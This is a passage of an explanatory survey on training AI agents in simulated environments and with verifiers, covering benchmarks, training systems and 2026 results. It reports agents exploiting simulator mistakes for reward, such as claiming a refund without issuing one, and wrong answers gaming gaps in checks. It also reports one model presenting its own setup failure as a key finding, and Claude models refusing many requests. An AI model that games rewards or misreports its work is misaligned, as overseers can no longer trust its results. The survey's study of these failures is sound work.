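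OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 49.57% of the items. Grok 4.6 was a distant second at 28.1%, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 26.4% and Qwen 3.8 Max solved 25.3%. All 20 models failed on 631 of the items, and only four items were solved by every model. More than half of the wrong answers contained an incorrect value, rather than only omitting or adding fields.

The researchers work for Patronus AI, which develops its own simulator, the Digital World Model, for training and testing agents. The simulator did not do well on the test, coming 19th with 5.21%, but Patronus AI still has an interest in showing that general-purpose models are poor simulators.

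Four Claude models refused more than half of the requests they received, nearly always because the provider's filters against cyberattacks had blocked the requests. Every refusal counted as a failure, so these models would have scored higher if they had answered every item. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of its items and solved 45% of the rest. The 45% isn't comparable with the other models' scores, since the items it answered may have been easier. A refusal is not evidence that the model would have predicted wrongly, though a simulator that often refuses is of little use.

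Success averaged 43.5% when the final action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only objects that it named, and 5.1% when it also changed objects that it did not name. The data can't separate the effect of changes to unnamed objects from that of a long history or a long answer. The researchers measured the changes directly for only 24 of the 977 items in the last group, and on those 24 the models succeeded 52% of the time. Nearly all the others are long audits, which the researchers assigned to the group by design. The audits have histories of hundreds of turns and require a long report in which every value must be right. All but 25 of the 977 items depend on something that happened more than 40 turns earlier.

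In one of these audits, a business system decides whether a resource may move from one status to another. The first message explains how to calculate its status from a number called its capability:

status = (capability + version) mod 4

Here "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4, and the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 3 stand for provisioned, active, suspended and retired. The resource starts with a capability of 819, which changes 48 times over hundreds of turns. The system never shows the new values, so a model has to calculate each one from the previous ones. The final capability is 89 and the version is 60. Their sum, 149, leaves a remainder of 1, so the resource is active and the system allows the request.

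GPT-6 Astra got 89 and answered correctly. Grok 4.6 got 262, which was wrong, but applied the formula to it correctly. Since 322 leaves a remainder of 2, it reported that the resource was suspended and that the system would deny the request. Astra solved 56 of the 76 audits of this kind, and the other 19 models solved four in total.

Exact scoring also marks some nearly correct answers as failures. In another audit, GPT-5.5 gave one account balance as −95 instead of −94, which made the total wrong too, but the other 88 values were correct.

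Differences between subjects are similarly hard to interpret. Average success was 28% in games and 12% in mathematics and science, but 87% of the mathematics and science items were in the hardest group, compared with 44% of the game items. Within that group, success was 4% to 7% in every subject.

The newest models in the comparison date from September 2026, and its results may soon be out of date. OpenAI's best score doubled in five months, since GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved only 25%. Part of the gain came from doing more of the calculation. On 357 of the hardest audits, Astra typically wrote about 29,000 tokens per answer, while GPT-6 Sol, a model from the same month, declined to answer 285, usually after about 1,300 tokens of reasoning.

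For the audits, an ordinary program is a better simulator than any of these models. Saban and colleagues wrote a second program from the rules given to the models, and it reproduced all 76 correct answers. A language model is more useful when nobody has written such a program, but then researchers have no easy way to get correct answers to test the model against.

### Why the same simulators rank first and fifteenth

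The larger Qwen simulator leads AgentWorldBench, but the smaller one came 15th on GlobeBench with 14.46%. Size partly explains the difference, because Saban and colleagues tested only the smaller simulator, which has 35 billion parameters and came fifth of 16 models on AgentWorldBench with a score of 56.4. It also faced newer competitors on GlobeBench.

Scoring also affects how models compare. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 on AgentWorldBench, almost the same as the smaller Qwen simulator. On GlobeBench it solved 20.0% of the items, over a third more than the simulator, even though the two tests draw on similar kinds of software. An answer in the right format with one wrong number earns most of the marks on AgentWorldBench but none on GlobeBench. The Qwen simulators were trained mainly for the kind of scoring AgentWorldBench uses, so their advantage would naturally shrink on GlobeBench.

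Which score matters depends on what the agent is learning to do. Realistic responses may be enough for an agent learning to read error messages and try again, but an agent learning to keep accounts needs the correct balance.

### How errors build up over many steps

EnvSimBench, AgentWorldBench and GlobeBench all test one prediction at a time, given a correct history. In a full simulation, each prediction becomes part of the history for the next, so an early mistake can make later predictions wrong. If a simulator is right with probability p at each step and its errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are correct is pⁿ.

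| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 1.2% | almost 0 |

At 95% accuracy per step, nearly two thirds of 20-step simulations would contain at least one error, and at 99%, fewer than one in five would. A simulator would need about 99.5% accuracy per step to get nine out of ten such simulations entirely right. The trained simulators of household games exceed that, but none of the models in the 2026 tests came close on the harder items.

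The formula can be too pessimistic because many errors don't affect the outcome, such as a wrong description of a product that the agent never considers buying. The Qwen-based WebShop simulator matched the real response 79% of the time, so by the formula only about 31% of five-step episodes would be free of errors. Yet its episodes worked in the real shop about two thirds as often as the agents' own attempts there.

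In other cases the formula is too optimistic. One wrong value can make later errors more likely, for example when the simulator calculates a status from a capability that is already wrong. An agent in training may also learn to trigger errors. Saban and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit a simulator's mistakes if they lead to rewards, so even a rare error can become common.

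Real observations can stop errors from accumulating. If a simulator with 95% accuracy per step restarts from the true state every five steps, each stretch has a 77% chance of being entirely correct, compared with 36% for an unbroken run of 20. Each restart requires getting the true state from the real environment, which is easy for a web shop but expensive for a chemistry experiment.

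## Agents trained in simulated environments and tested in real ones

A simulator that often predicts wrongly may still be good enough for training an agent. Researchers can test this by training an agent in simulation and then running it in the real environment. In several such experiments, the agent did about as well as one trained in the real environment, and sometimes better. How well the training worked depended heavily on the facts the simulator was given at the start and on how the researchers decided whether the agent had succeeded.

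### The training loop

The agent receives a task, such as moving a meeting to a free hour, and chooses an action, such as opening the calendar. The simulator takes the history and the action and writes the response that the calendar program would give. The two alternate until the agent finishes or runs out of turns. A judge, often the same language model, then assigns a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

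The training program has the agent attempt each task several times and compares the results. Under GRPO, the method in most of the experiments below, each attempt gets a score:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The program then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, they all score the same and the agent learns nothing.

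A simulator can mislead an agent with wrong responses or wrong rewards. Liu and colleagues warn that the two problems are linked, because an unnoticed error in the simulated state can make a failed attempt look successful.

In most of these studies, the "real" environment is itself a program, such as a test version of an online shop or a household game. Good results there show that the simulator can replace that program, which is easier than replacing an actual shop or kitchen.

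### Training with an untrained simulator

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini as the simulator without training it for the purpose. Their system, Simia, gives the model a description of the available tools, the format of responses, the history so far and one example session. The model can't see the real program or its data, so it invents the details it needs. It also judges whether the agent succeeded.

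The main test was OfficeBench, a set of tasks in programs such as Word, Excel, email and a calendar. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, learned from 30,000 simulated sessions, which larger models had written using 76 real sessions as examples. Its success rate rose from 27.5% to 57.8% on tasks that need two applications, and from 10.9% to 27.3% on tasks that need three. Reinforcement learning on single-application tasks then raised these rates to 60.8% and 28.6% when the agent practiced in the real programs, and to 64.7% and 34.5% when it practiced in simulation.

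The percentages are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so the simulator's lead is probably two or three tasks in each. That is too few to show that simulation was better, but it suggests that simulation was not much worse. Simulation may also have had an advantage unrelated to fidelity. The real program returned short, fixed error messages, whereas o4-mini explained what had gone wrong, for instance that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break. These explanations are more useful to an agent in training, even though they predict the program's output poorly.

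The larger gain, from the 30,000 simulated sessions, may also have come from the small model copying stronger agents, since GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the agent's actions in those sessions as well as the program's responses. On customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, reinforcement learning in simulation added only 1.7 points to the score of an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from simulated sessions.

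### A simulator trained on recorded steps

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained their simulator on records of real sessions. Their system, DreamGym, uses a model with 8 billion parameters that reasons about an action before predicting its result. The model describes a web page as a short list of products and buttons, without the underlying code. For each prediction, the system retrieves similar steps from a store that starts with real records and grows as the agent practises.

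DreamGym also generates new tasks, mostly variations on those that the agent solves about half the time. GRPO learns by comparing the rewards from several attempts at the same task, and those rewards vary most on tasks like these. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters. WebArena consists of working copies of websites. The second column gives the number of real steps used to train the agent. A session often has about ten steps.

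| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded sessions | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| GRPO in simulation | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| GRPO in simulation, then in the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

Training in simulation worked as well as real practice in the shop but worse in the household game, where it was no better than imitation. On WebArena it worked better than real practice, probably because the real sites are slow to run and hard to reset, so an agent gets little useful practice there. Success rates on WebArena were still low. They are above 30% in the paper's text but 9.1% to 14.5% in its results table.

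The zero in the table doesn't count the real steps used to train the simulator. Chen and colleagues tried training it on between 2,000 and 40,000 real steps, and 10,000 were enough for an agent to exceed 50% in the shop. DreamGym therefore shows that a simulator can get more practice out of a limited set of records, much as rewriting gets more training out of a limited set of documents. In the last row, a short period of real practice after simulation produced better agents than 16 times as much real practice alone, which supports combining the two.

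Some of the benefit came from the choice of tasks. When the researchers switched off the generation of new tasks, success in the shop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. Without the simulator's reasoning, it fell to 55.8%.

### A simulator trained on 10 million sessions

*Qwen-AgentWorld* is a far larger effort, with simulators trained on more than 10 million recordings of agents interacting with real environments. The Qwen Team ran terminals, software tools, browsers, desktop computers and Android phones on its own machines and had AI agents carry out automatically generated tasks in them. It also used public terminal recordings and logs, and sessions from its earlier work on agents.

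Training had three stages. First, the models learned to predict the environment's responses token by token. They also trained on texts about subjects such as law, medicine and finance, because simulating a hospital's software, for example, takes some medical knowledge. The loss excluded most responses that merely repeated the agent's request, since these contain little information about the environment. Next, the models learned from 7,094 examples with written reasoning to work out an action's consequences before answering. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded accurate predictions on sessions drawn from a pool of about 92,000. A language-model judge supplied 90% of the reward, and exact checks supplied the rest.

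The team then used the largest simulator to train agents for OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI agents that was absent from the simulator's training data. They expanded a small set of real sessions into 4,000 simulated environments. An agent with 35 billion parameters improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, served as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. Qwen3.6-Plus had scored 50.8 on the team's fidelity test, compared with 58.7 for the trained simulator, so training in a more accurate simulator does seem to produce better agents.

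### Learning to search in an invented world

The simulators predicted real responses least accurately in web search. The Qwen Team avoided this problem by inventing the facts. It built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 consistent entries. One world might contain the smartphone market of 2029, with real brands but fictional phone models. A program queried the database for an answer, and a language model wrote a question to fit it. The simulator then acted as a search engine for that world, inventing web pages that agreed with the database.

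In the test, WideSearch, an agent fills in tables using the real web. Its main score, F1, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries it found. Training in the invented worlds raised the 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3. A much larger agent improved from 70.1 to 74.0.

An agent can learn to search in a fictional world because searching well depends little on particular facts. It has to notice that a query was too broad, try other words, open the promising pages and compare what they contain. These habits work equally well whether or not the phones exist. Invented facts also keep the agent from answering from memory, so it has to search. It is less likely to mistake a made-up figure for a real one than if the simulator imitated real search results and got them wrong. The database also provides the correct answer needed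 to compute the reward. The simulator must accurately reproduce how a search engine responds to queries, and the agent learns how to search without learning any facts about the world.

The team also trained the same agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, that agent reached 45.6, compared with 50.3 for the one trained in simulation. The difference partly reflects training design, because the team had instructed the simulator to write search summaries that "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open the pages. The number of pages opened per task rose from 2.5 to 4.0 in simulation but fell from 2.5 to 1.5 with live search, because the real summaries often contained enough to answer the training questions.

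Opening more pages helps in a test that requires complete tables. But a developer could also shorten the summaries from a live search engine, and the team didn't report trying this. The result shows that a simulator makes it easy to create demanding practice, but it doesn't show that simulated search is inherently better than real search. The comparison also covers only early training, and the simulator's developers designed and ran it.

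Another of the team's experiments complicates the comparison further, because it suggests that an agent can learn a great deal from recorded interactions directly, without a separate simulator. The team trained the same 35-billion-parameter starting model to predict how real environments respond, without giving it any practice as an agent. The model's WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, about as high as that of the agent trained with live search. Its scores on six other tests rose by 3 to 11 points. On terminal tasks, the share of its explicit predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

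### Why the starting state matters

Simulation alone did not help in a test with other software tools, Tool Decathlon, which has tasks across 32 applications. The 35-billion-parameter agent scored 32.4% before training and 31.5% after practising with the simulator. When the team added instructions that controlled the simulation, the agent reached 36.1%. These percentages fit a test of 108 tasks, in which case the agent solved one task fewer than before training without the instructions and four more with them. The difference was clearer on a second test, MCPMark, where the score rose from 21.5% to 24.6% without the instructions and to 33.8% with them.

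The instructions specified when the simulator should return an error, hold back part of a result or leave a batch of operations half finished, and what final state would count as success. The agent therefore got both harder practice and a better-defined task, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The Qwen Team attributes the failure without instructions to a lack of grounding, meaning that the simulator had too few fixed facts to base its responses on.

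Suppose an agent has to delete the older of two backup files. If the prompt doesn't list the files, the simulator has to make up their names and dates when the agent first asks, and it may give different dates later. The judge then can't tell which file was older, so the reward is partly random. Listing the files in the prompt removes both problems. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Li, Wang and colleagues that a simulated shop became far more reliable once it started from real search results.

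### Writing the environment as a program

A developer can avoid many of these inconsistencies by having a language model write a program that serves as the environment. The program stores the state in a database, so a deleted file stays deleted. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 such environments, starting from the names of 100 popular websites and services. For each environment, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks, designed a database to support them, filled it with sample records, and wrote the tools for the agent to use and the code to check the results. If the code failed to run, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again. This cost about $57 per 100 environments.

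The researchers trained agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in 526 of these environments. For comparison, they trained others on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the environment's responses. They also tried three ways of assigning the reward in the executable environments: a language model judged the session, a program inspected the database, or the language model judged the session with access to the program's findings. The table gives average scores on tests of calling software functions (BFCLv3), serving customers (τ²-bench) and using real online tools (MCP-Universe).

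| Environment and reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| Simulated by GPT-5 | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Executable, language-model judge | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Executable, program check | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Executable, both | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues say that executable environments did better than simulation because they are more consistent. The middle rows suggest that consistency is only part of the reason, since executable environments with a weaker reward were hardly better than the GPT-5 simulation. A program can misjudge an attempt when the environment has a bug, and a language model can miss a change in the database, but using both corrects some of these mistakes.

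Two language models that reviewed 100 of the generated programs found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, and judged that bugs made 12–14% of the tasks impossible. But only about 4% of attempts during training ran into an environment error. The variety of environments also mattered. Training in just ten environments made the smallest agent much worse, while 100 produced large gains and 526 produced more.

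*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, recommends simulating an environment in code when it has fixed rules that someone can write down, and with a language model when its behaviour depends on broad knowledge, as on the open web. The survey also notes that there is no general standard for deciding whether a generated environment is correct. That may not matter much for training general skills, because an invented shop, for example, only has to behave like a shop that could exist.

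### Rebuilding an environment from records

A company that wants an agent for its own internal system needs a simulation of that system. The company may have records of past sessions but no copy of the system that an agent can safely practise in. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trace2Env, a simulator for such cases. A language model turns the recorded sessions into a "worldbook", which lists the possible actions, the rules that seem to govern them and examples of real responses. During a simulation, another language model consults the worldbook and keeps a separate record of the current state. A program checks each proposed change against the rules before accepting it.

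The researchers tested Trace2Env by replaying an agent's simulated actions in the real environment, as Li, Wang and colleagues had done with their simulators. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in each case.

| Environment and simulator | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ordinary prompt | 97 | 3 |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 88 | 85 |
| SciWorld, ordinary prompt | 92.5 | 45 |
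| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 87.5 | 60 |

When the agent worked in the real environments from the start, its success rate was 93% in ALFWorld and 85% in SciWorld. With an ordinary prompt, the simulator made the agent appear to do very well, but almost none of the agent's solutions to household tasks worked in the real environment. In one case, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command that the real game doesn't support. The simulator accepted the command and kept treating the box as put down, so the agent appeared to finish the task. Trace2Env correctly left the box in the agent's hands, and the agent then found the command that worked.

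In tests on terminal sessions, adding examples of real responses to a basic description of the environment raised the prediction score by about 2.5 points, while adding only general rules did not help. Long and colleagues have not yet trained agents in these simulations, so the results show that actions transfer from simulated to real environments, but not that learning does. Another system, Terminal-Universe, uses recorded sessions to rebuild executable terminal environments.

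### Exploiting the simulator's mistakes

The 97% success rate in ALFWorld came from an agent that had no chance to learn the simulator's weaknesses. Saban and colleagues warn that an agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn to exploit them. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described this problem in their 2018 paper *World Models*, which shares its title with the later survey. Their agent practised dodging monsters' fireballs in a neural network's imitation of a game. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, which would not work in the real game.

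*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this failure mathematically. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. Let J(π) be the average total reward it earns in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) the average it earns in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

For example, an agent that checks each order before issuing a refund might succeed 80% of the time in both the real shop and the simulator. Another agent that just says it has issued the refund might succeed 20% of the time in the real shop but 90% in the simulator, so training in the simulator would favour it.

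The paper proves that such pairs are essentially unavoidable when training can adjust the probability of every action continuously. The exceptions are simulators that rank all policies exactly as the real environment does, and cases where every policy earns the same reward. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find a harmful pair or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan without risking more than a chosen amount of exploitation.

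*LOGIGEN* (2026) measures exploitation in a setting close to those above. Agents learned to help simulated users, and the researchers varied how predictable the users' wording was. Agents trained with highly predictable users earned higher rewards in training, and earned them sooner. Their training reward kept rising, but their performance eventually declined when a different model played the user. They had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from the simulator they trained with. Agents trained with more varied users held up better. Because a language model also played the users in the test, the experiment doesn't show how large the loss would be with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated users generally create an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates.

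Robot researchers face the same problem with simulators that generate video. *WoVR* (2026) shows one simulator depicting a successful grasp when the real robot missed. *HaWMPO* (2026) reduced the reward for sequences that looked unreliable, which raised success by 6.9 points over a similar training method.

These findings make a final test in the real environment essential. The agents in the Simia, DreamGym and Qwen-AgentWorld experiments improved on such tests, so any exploitation did not cancel out what they learned. But most of that training was short (Simia's reinforcement learning lasted 64 steps), and the decline in *LOGIGEN* appeared only after an initial improvement.

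### How much real interaction each result required

The amount of real interaction data behind these results varies enormously.

| System | Real interaction data | Tested result |
|---|---|---|
| Simia | 76 sessions for office tasks, 668 for web and computer tasks, about 5,000 for customer service | Agents improved in the original programs |
| DreamGym | 2,000 to 40,000 steps for the simulator, plus an optional 5,000 for the agent | Matched real practice in one of three environments and beat it in another |
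| Qwen-AgentWorld | More than 10 million sessions | Agents improved on real search and tool use |
| Agent World Model | None, only 100 names of websites and services | Agents improved on three outside tests |
| Trace2Env | 3 to 50 sessions for most environments | Actions transferred, but no agent training yet |

These small figures don't include the data that the general-purpose models had already learned from. GPT-5 could generate a plausible shop from little more than a name because it had learned from vast amounts of natural data about shops and software. Trace2Env needed only 40 sessions for ALFWorld, while the small simulators that Li, Wang and colleagues trained needed about 20,000 before their accuracy leveled off. They were somewhat more reliable, however, with a consistency of 0.96 compared with 0.91 for Trace2Env.

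General knowledge substitutes less well for recorded sessions when an agent has to work in one particular system. Trace2Env's prediction score for terminals rose from 64.9 with 20 recorded sessions to 66.4 with all 36 available, and it was still rising.

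## Mathematics, software and games, where answers can be checked

A model's mistakes do less harm when a separate program, called a verifier, can tell good results from bad ones. Many problems in mathematics, software and games have a verifier. Their answers can be computed from known rules, so a model can produce correct new training data without anyone measuring the world. Models have made some of their fastest progress in these fields, but a verifier can check only part of what a mathematician or programmer does.

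### Generating, checking and training

In the basic method, a model proposes many answers to a problem, a verifier checks each one, and the developer trains the model on those that pass. The improved model then repeats the process and solves some problems it couldn't solve before. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku.

A low success rate is tolerable if each attempt takes little compute. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). In practice, attempts by one model tend to share misconceptions, so reaching 95% may take more than 300.

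Errors by the verifier are more serious. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts with a 1% success rate, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 100 and another 99, so about half of the new training data is wrong. For a success rate p and a false acceptance rate f,

wrong share = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Success rate | Wrong share if f = 1% | Wrong share if f = 0.01% |
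|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be useless for hard ones, where new data would be most valuable. Repeating the loop makes this worse if the accepted wrong answers exploit the same gap in the check. If all 99 do, the next model will exploit that gap about as often as it solves the problem, and the verifier will keep accepting both kinds of answer.

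### Learning from rules alone

The classic example of this loop is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. Before moving, the program uses these estimates to explore hundreds of continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would choose by itself. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the moves that the search chose and the final result. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

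Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6.

Chess suits this method unusually well. Its rules provide a perfect simulator as well as a perfect verifier, because a move has the same effect in a simulated game as on a real board. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage of training. Mathematics and programming have no opponent, so someone has to keep providing problems of suitable difficulty.

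### Problems that a model sets itself

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model sets its own problems. Each consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. For example, a program might reverse a list and drop the first item, turning [3, 1, 2] into [1, 3]. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives [1, 3], or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. Other inputs, such as [3, 1, 7], also give [1, 3], so the system checks a proposed input by running the program on it.

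The Python interpreter that runs the programs is the verifier. It runs each new program twice, and the system rejects programs that fail, use unsafe packages or give different outputs. The same model then attempts the problem several times and earns a reward for each correct answer. As the setter of the problem, it earns

reward = 1 − average success rate

but nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved seven times earns 0.125, so the model learns to set the hardest problems that it can still sometimes solve.

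The researchers gave the system only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that specialises in code. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on standard coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although the model had practised only on programs. The overall average rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems used 57,000 of them and averaged 48.6%. It scored higher in mathematics, at 41.6%, so the self-taught model's lead came from coding. The lead is small for tests of this kind. On one contest, the self-taught model rose from 6.7% to 20.0% by solving six problems out of 30 instead of two.

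The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. AlphaZero began with random parameters, whereas the Qwen model had already learned from a lot of natural text and code. The gains also depended on the starting model. The Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, and the one with 14 billion gained 13.2. Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters and started with a much lower score, gained only 3.2. Self-generated problems probably help a model use and extend the skills it already has more than they create new ones.

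According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, generated tasks must be solvable, varied and matched to the model's current ability. Later systems have tried to meet these conditions on tasks that are harder to check than short programs. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes Agent0, which treats the majority answer among a model's own attempts as correct. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 60% of the time, the majority of 15 independent attempts is right 79% of the time. At 40%, the majority is right only 21% of the time, so training usually reinforces the wrong answer. Other successors use outside material; SPICE, for example, takes its questions and reference answers from documents.

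*Explorer-Zero* (2026), which has one of the year's strongest results, trains agents to complete long tasks in software. A model creates each task by first carrying out a series of actions in the environment, then basing the task and its correct outcome on what happened, which ensures that the task is possible. The agent also earns rewards for completing parts of the task. In AppWorld, a test environment of everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.67% of tasks, compared with 62.65% for one trained on tasks prepared by people. The gap was larger in most of the other comparisons, so human-made tasks still have an advantage.

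### Training on computer-checked proofs

A verifier such as Lean can almost eliminate false acceptances of mathematical proofs, because it checks every step and rejects even a long proof if one step is invalid. However, *OProver* (2026) notes that good pairs of formal theorems and proofs are still too scarce for training. Its system adds each newly verified proof to its training data and to a library that the model can consult in later attempts. It also trains the model on examples of repaired proofs and on harder theorems that remain unsolved.

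*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes another way to build up a collection of problems. The developers had a model translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, simplified some of them to create easier ones, and took the hardest problems from competitions. Lean checked this initial collection. The developers then added systematically altered versions, more than Lean could check one by one, so the expanded collection is somewhat less certain to be correct.

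Even a perfect proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 is 0. A translator who writes "a − b = 0" to mean that a equals b has stated only that a is no greater than b. Lean will accept a valid proof of that weaker statement, and a model will train on it as a solution to the original problem.

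### Mathematical results in 2026 and the data behind them

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI whose answers a program can check. The best model scored about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

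Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The truth of the hypothesis was a computable fact in the sense used earlier, since it follows from axioms mathematicians already had. Finding the proof took an enormous amount of reasoning but no new measurements.

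Models have also improved quickly at games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the strongest models win more than nine in ten attempts at the strategy video game Slay the Spire on its basic difficulty. Half a year earlier, they had struggled to beat it.

Too little is public to credit these results to synthetic data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too general to show what generated data contributed. Anthropic has revealed slightly more about two of its 2026 releases, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it describes as configurations of a single model. It says the model's training data was a proprietary mix of material from the public web, other datasets (some private) and "synthetic data generated by other models". *Behold Mythos!*, a review by DeepLearning.AI,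 still lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's description also doesn't identify the model behind the Riemann proof.

A verifier can also help a model without contributing training data. While working on a problem, the model can submit a step to Lean, read the error message and try again. The Riemann proof therefore shows what a model can achieve when a program can check its work, but we can't tell from it how much of the model's skill came from training on checked proofs.

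### What the checks miss

Software tests are weaker verifiers than Lean because they run a program on only a few inputs. For example, if tests for a leap-year function use only 2000, 2023 and 2024, a function that accepts every year divisible by four will pass, even though it wrongly accepts 1900. Random testing can miss such faults too. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 50 random tests will miss it 61% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes avoiding the errors of a learned judge as the main advantage of automatic checks, but notes that a model may find incorrect answers that pass. This will probably happen most on hard tasks, where fewer of the model's answers are correct.

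A check also can't determine whether a problem was worth solving. Lean would certify a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 just as it would certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had decided long before 2026 that the hypothesis mattered, partly because many other results depended on it. Researchers often have to decide which problems are worth solving, and they rarely have a verifier for those decisions.

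Epoch AI tested how well models handle such decisions by giving them its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye graded six models on tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, using the standards for human employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand over the task. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models were generally better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment.

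In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A test of whether the experiment's code ran would not have caught this mistake. Astra did not consider that a surprising result might come from its own setup.

A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which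 would make them poor verifiers of their own research. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, and Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

Models are also unreliable judges of other people's research. In *TASTE* (2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. People agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time, so the labels themselves are uncertain. A developer who used that model to select research ideas for training would choose the one experts considered worse four times in ten.

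### Whether the skills carry over

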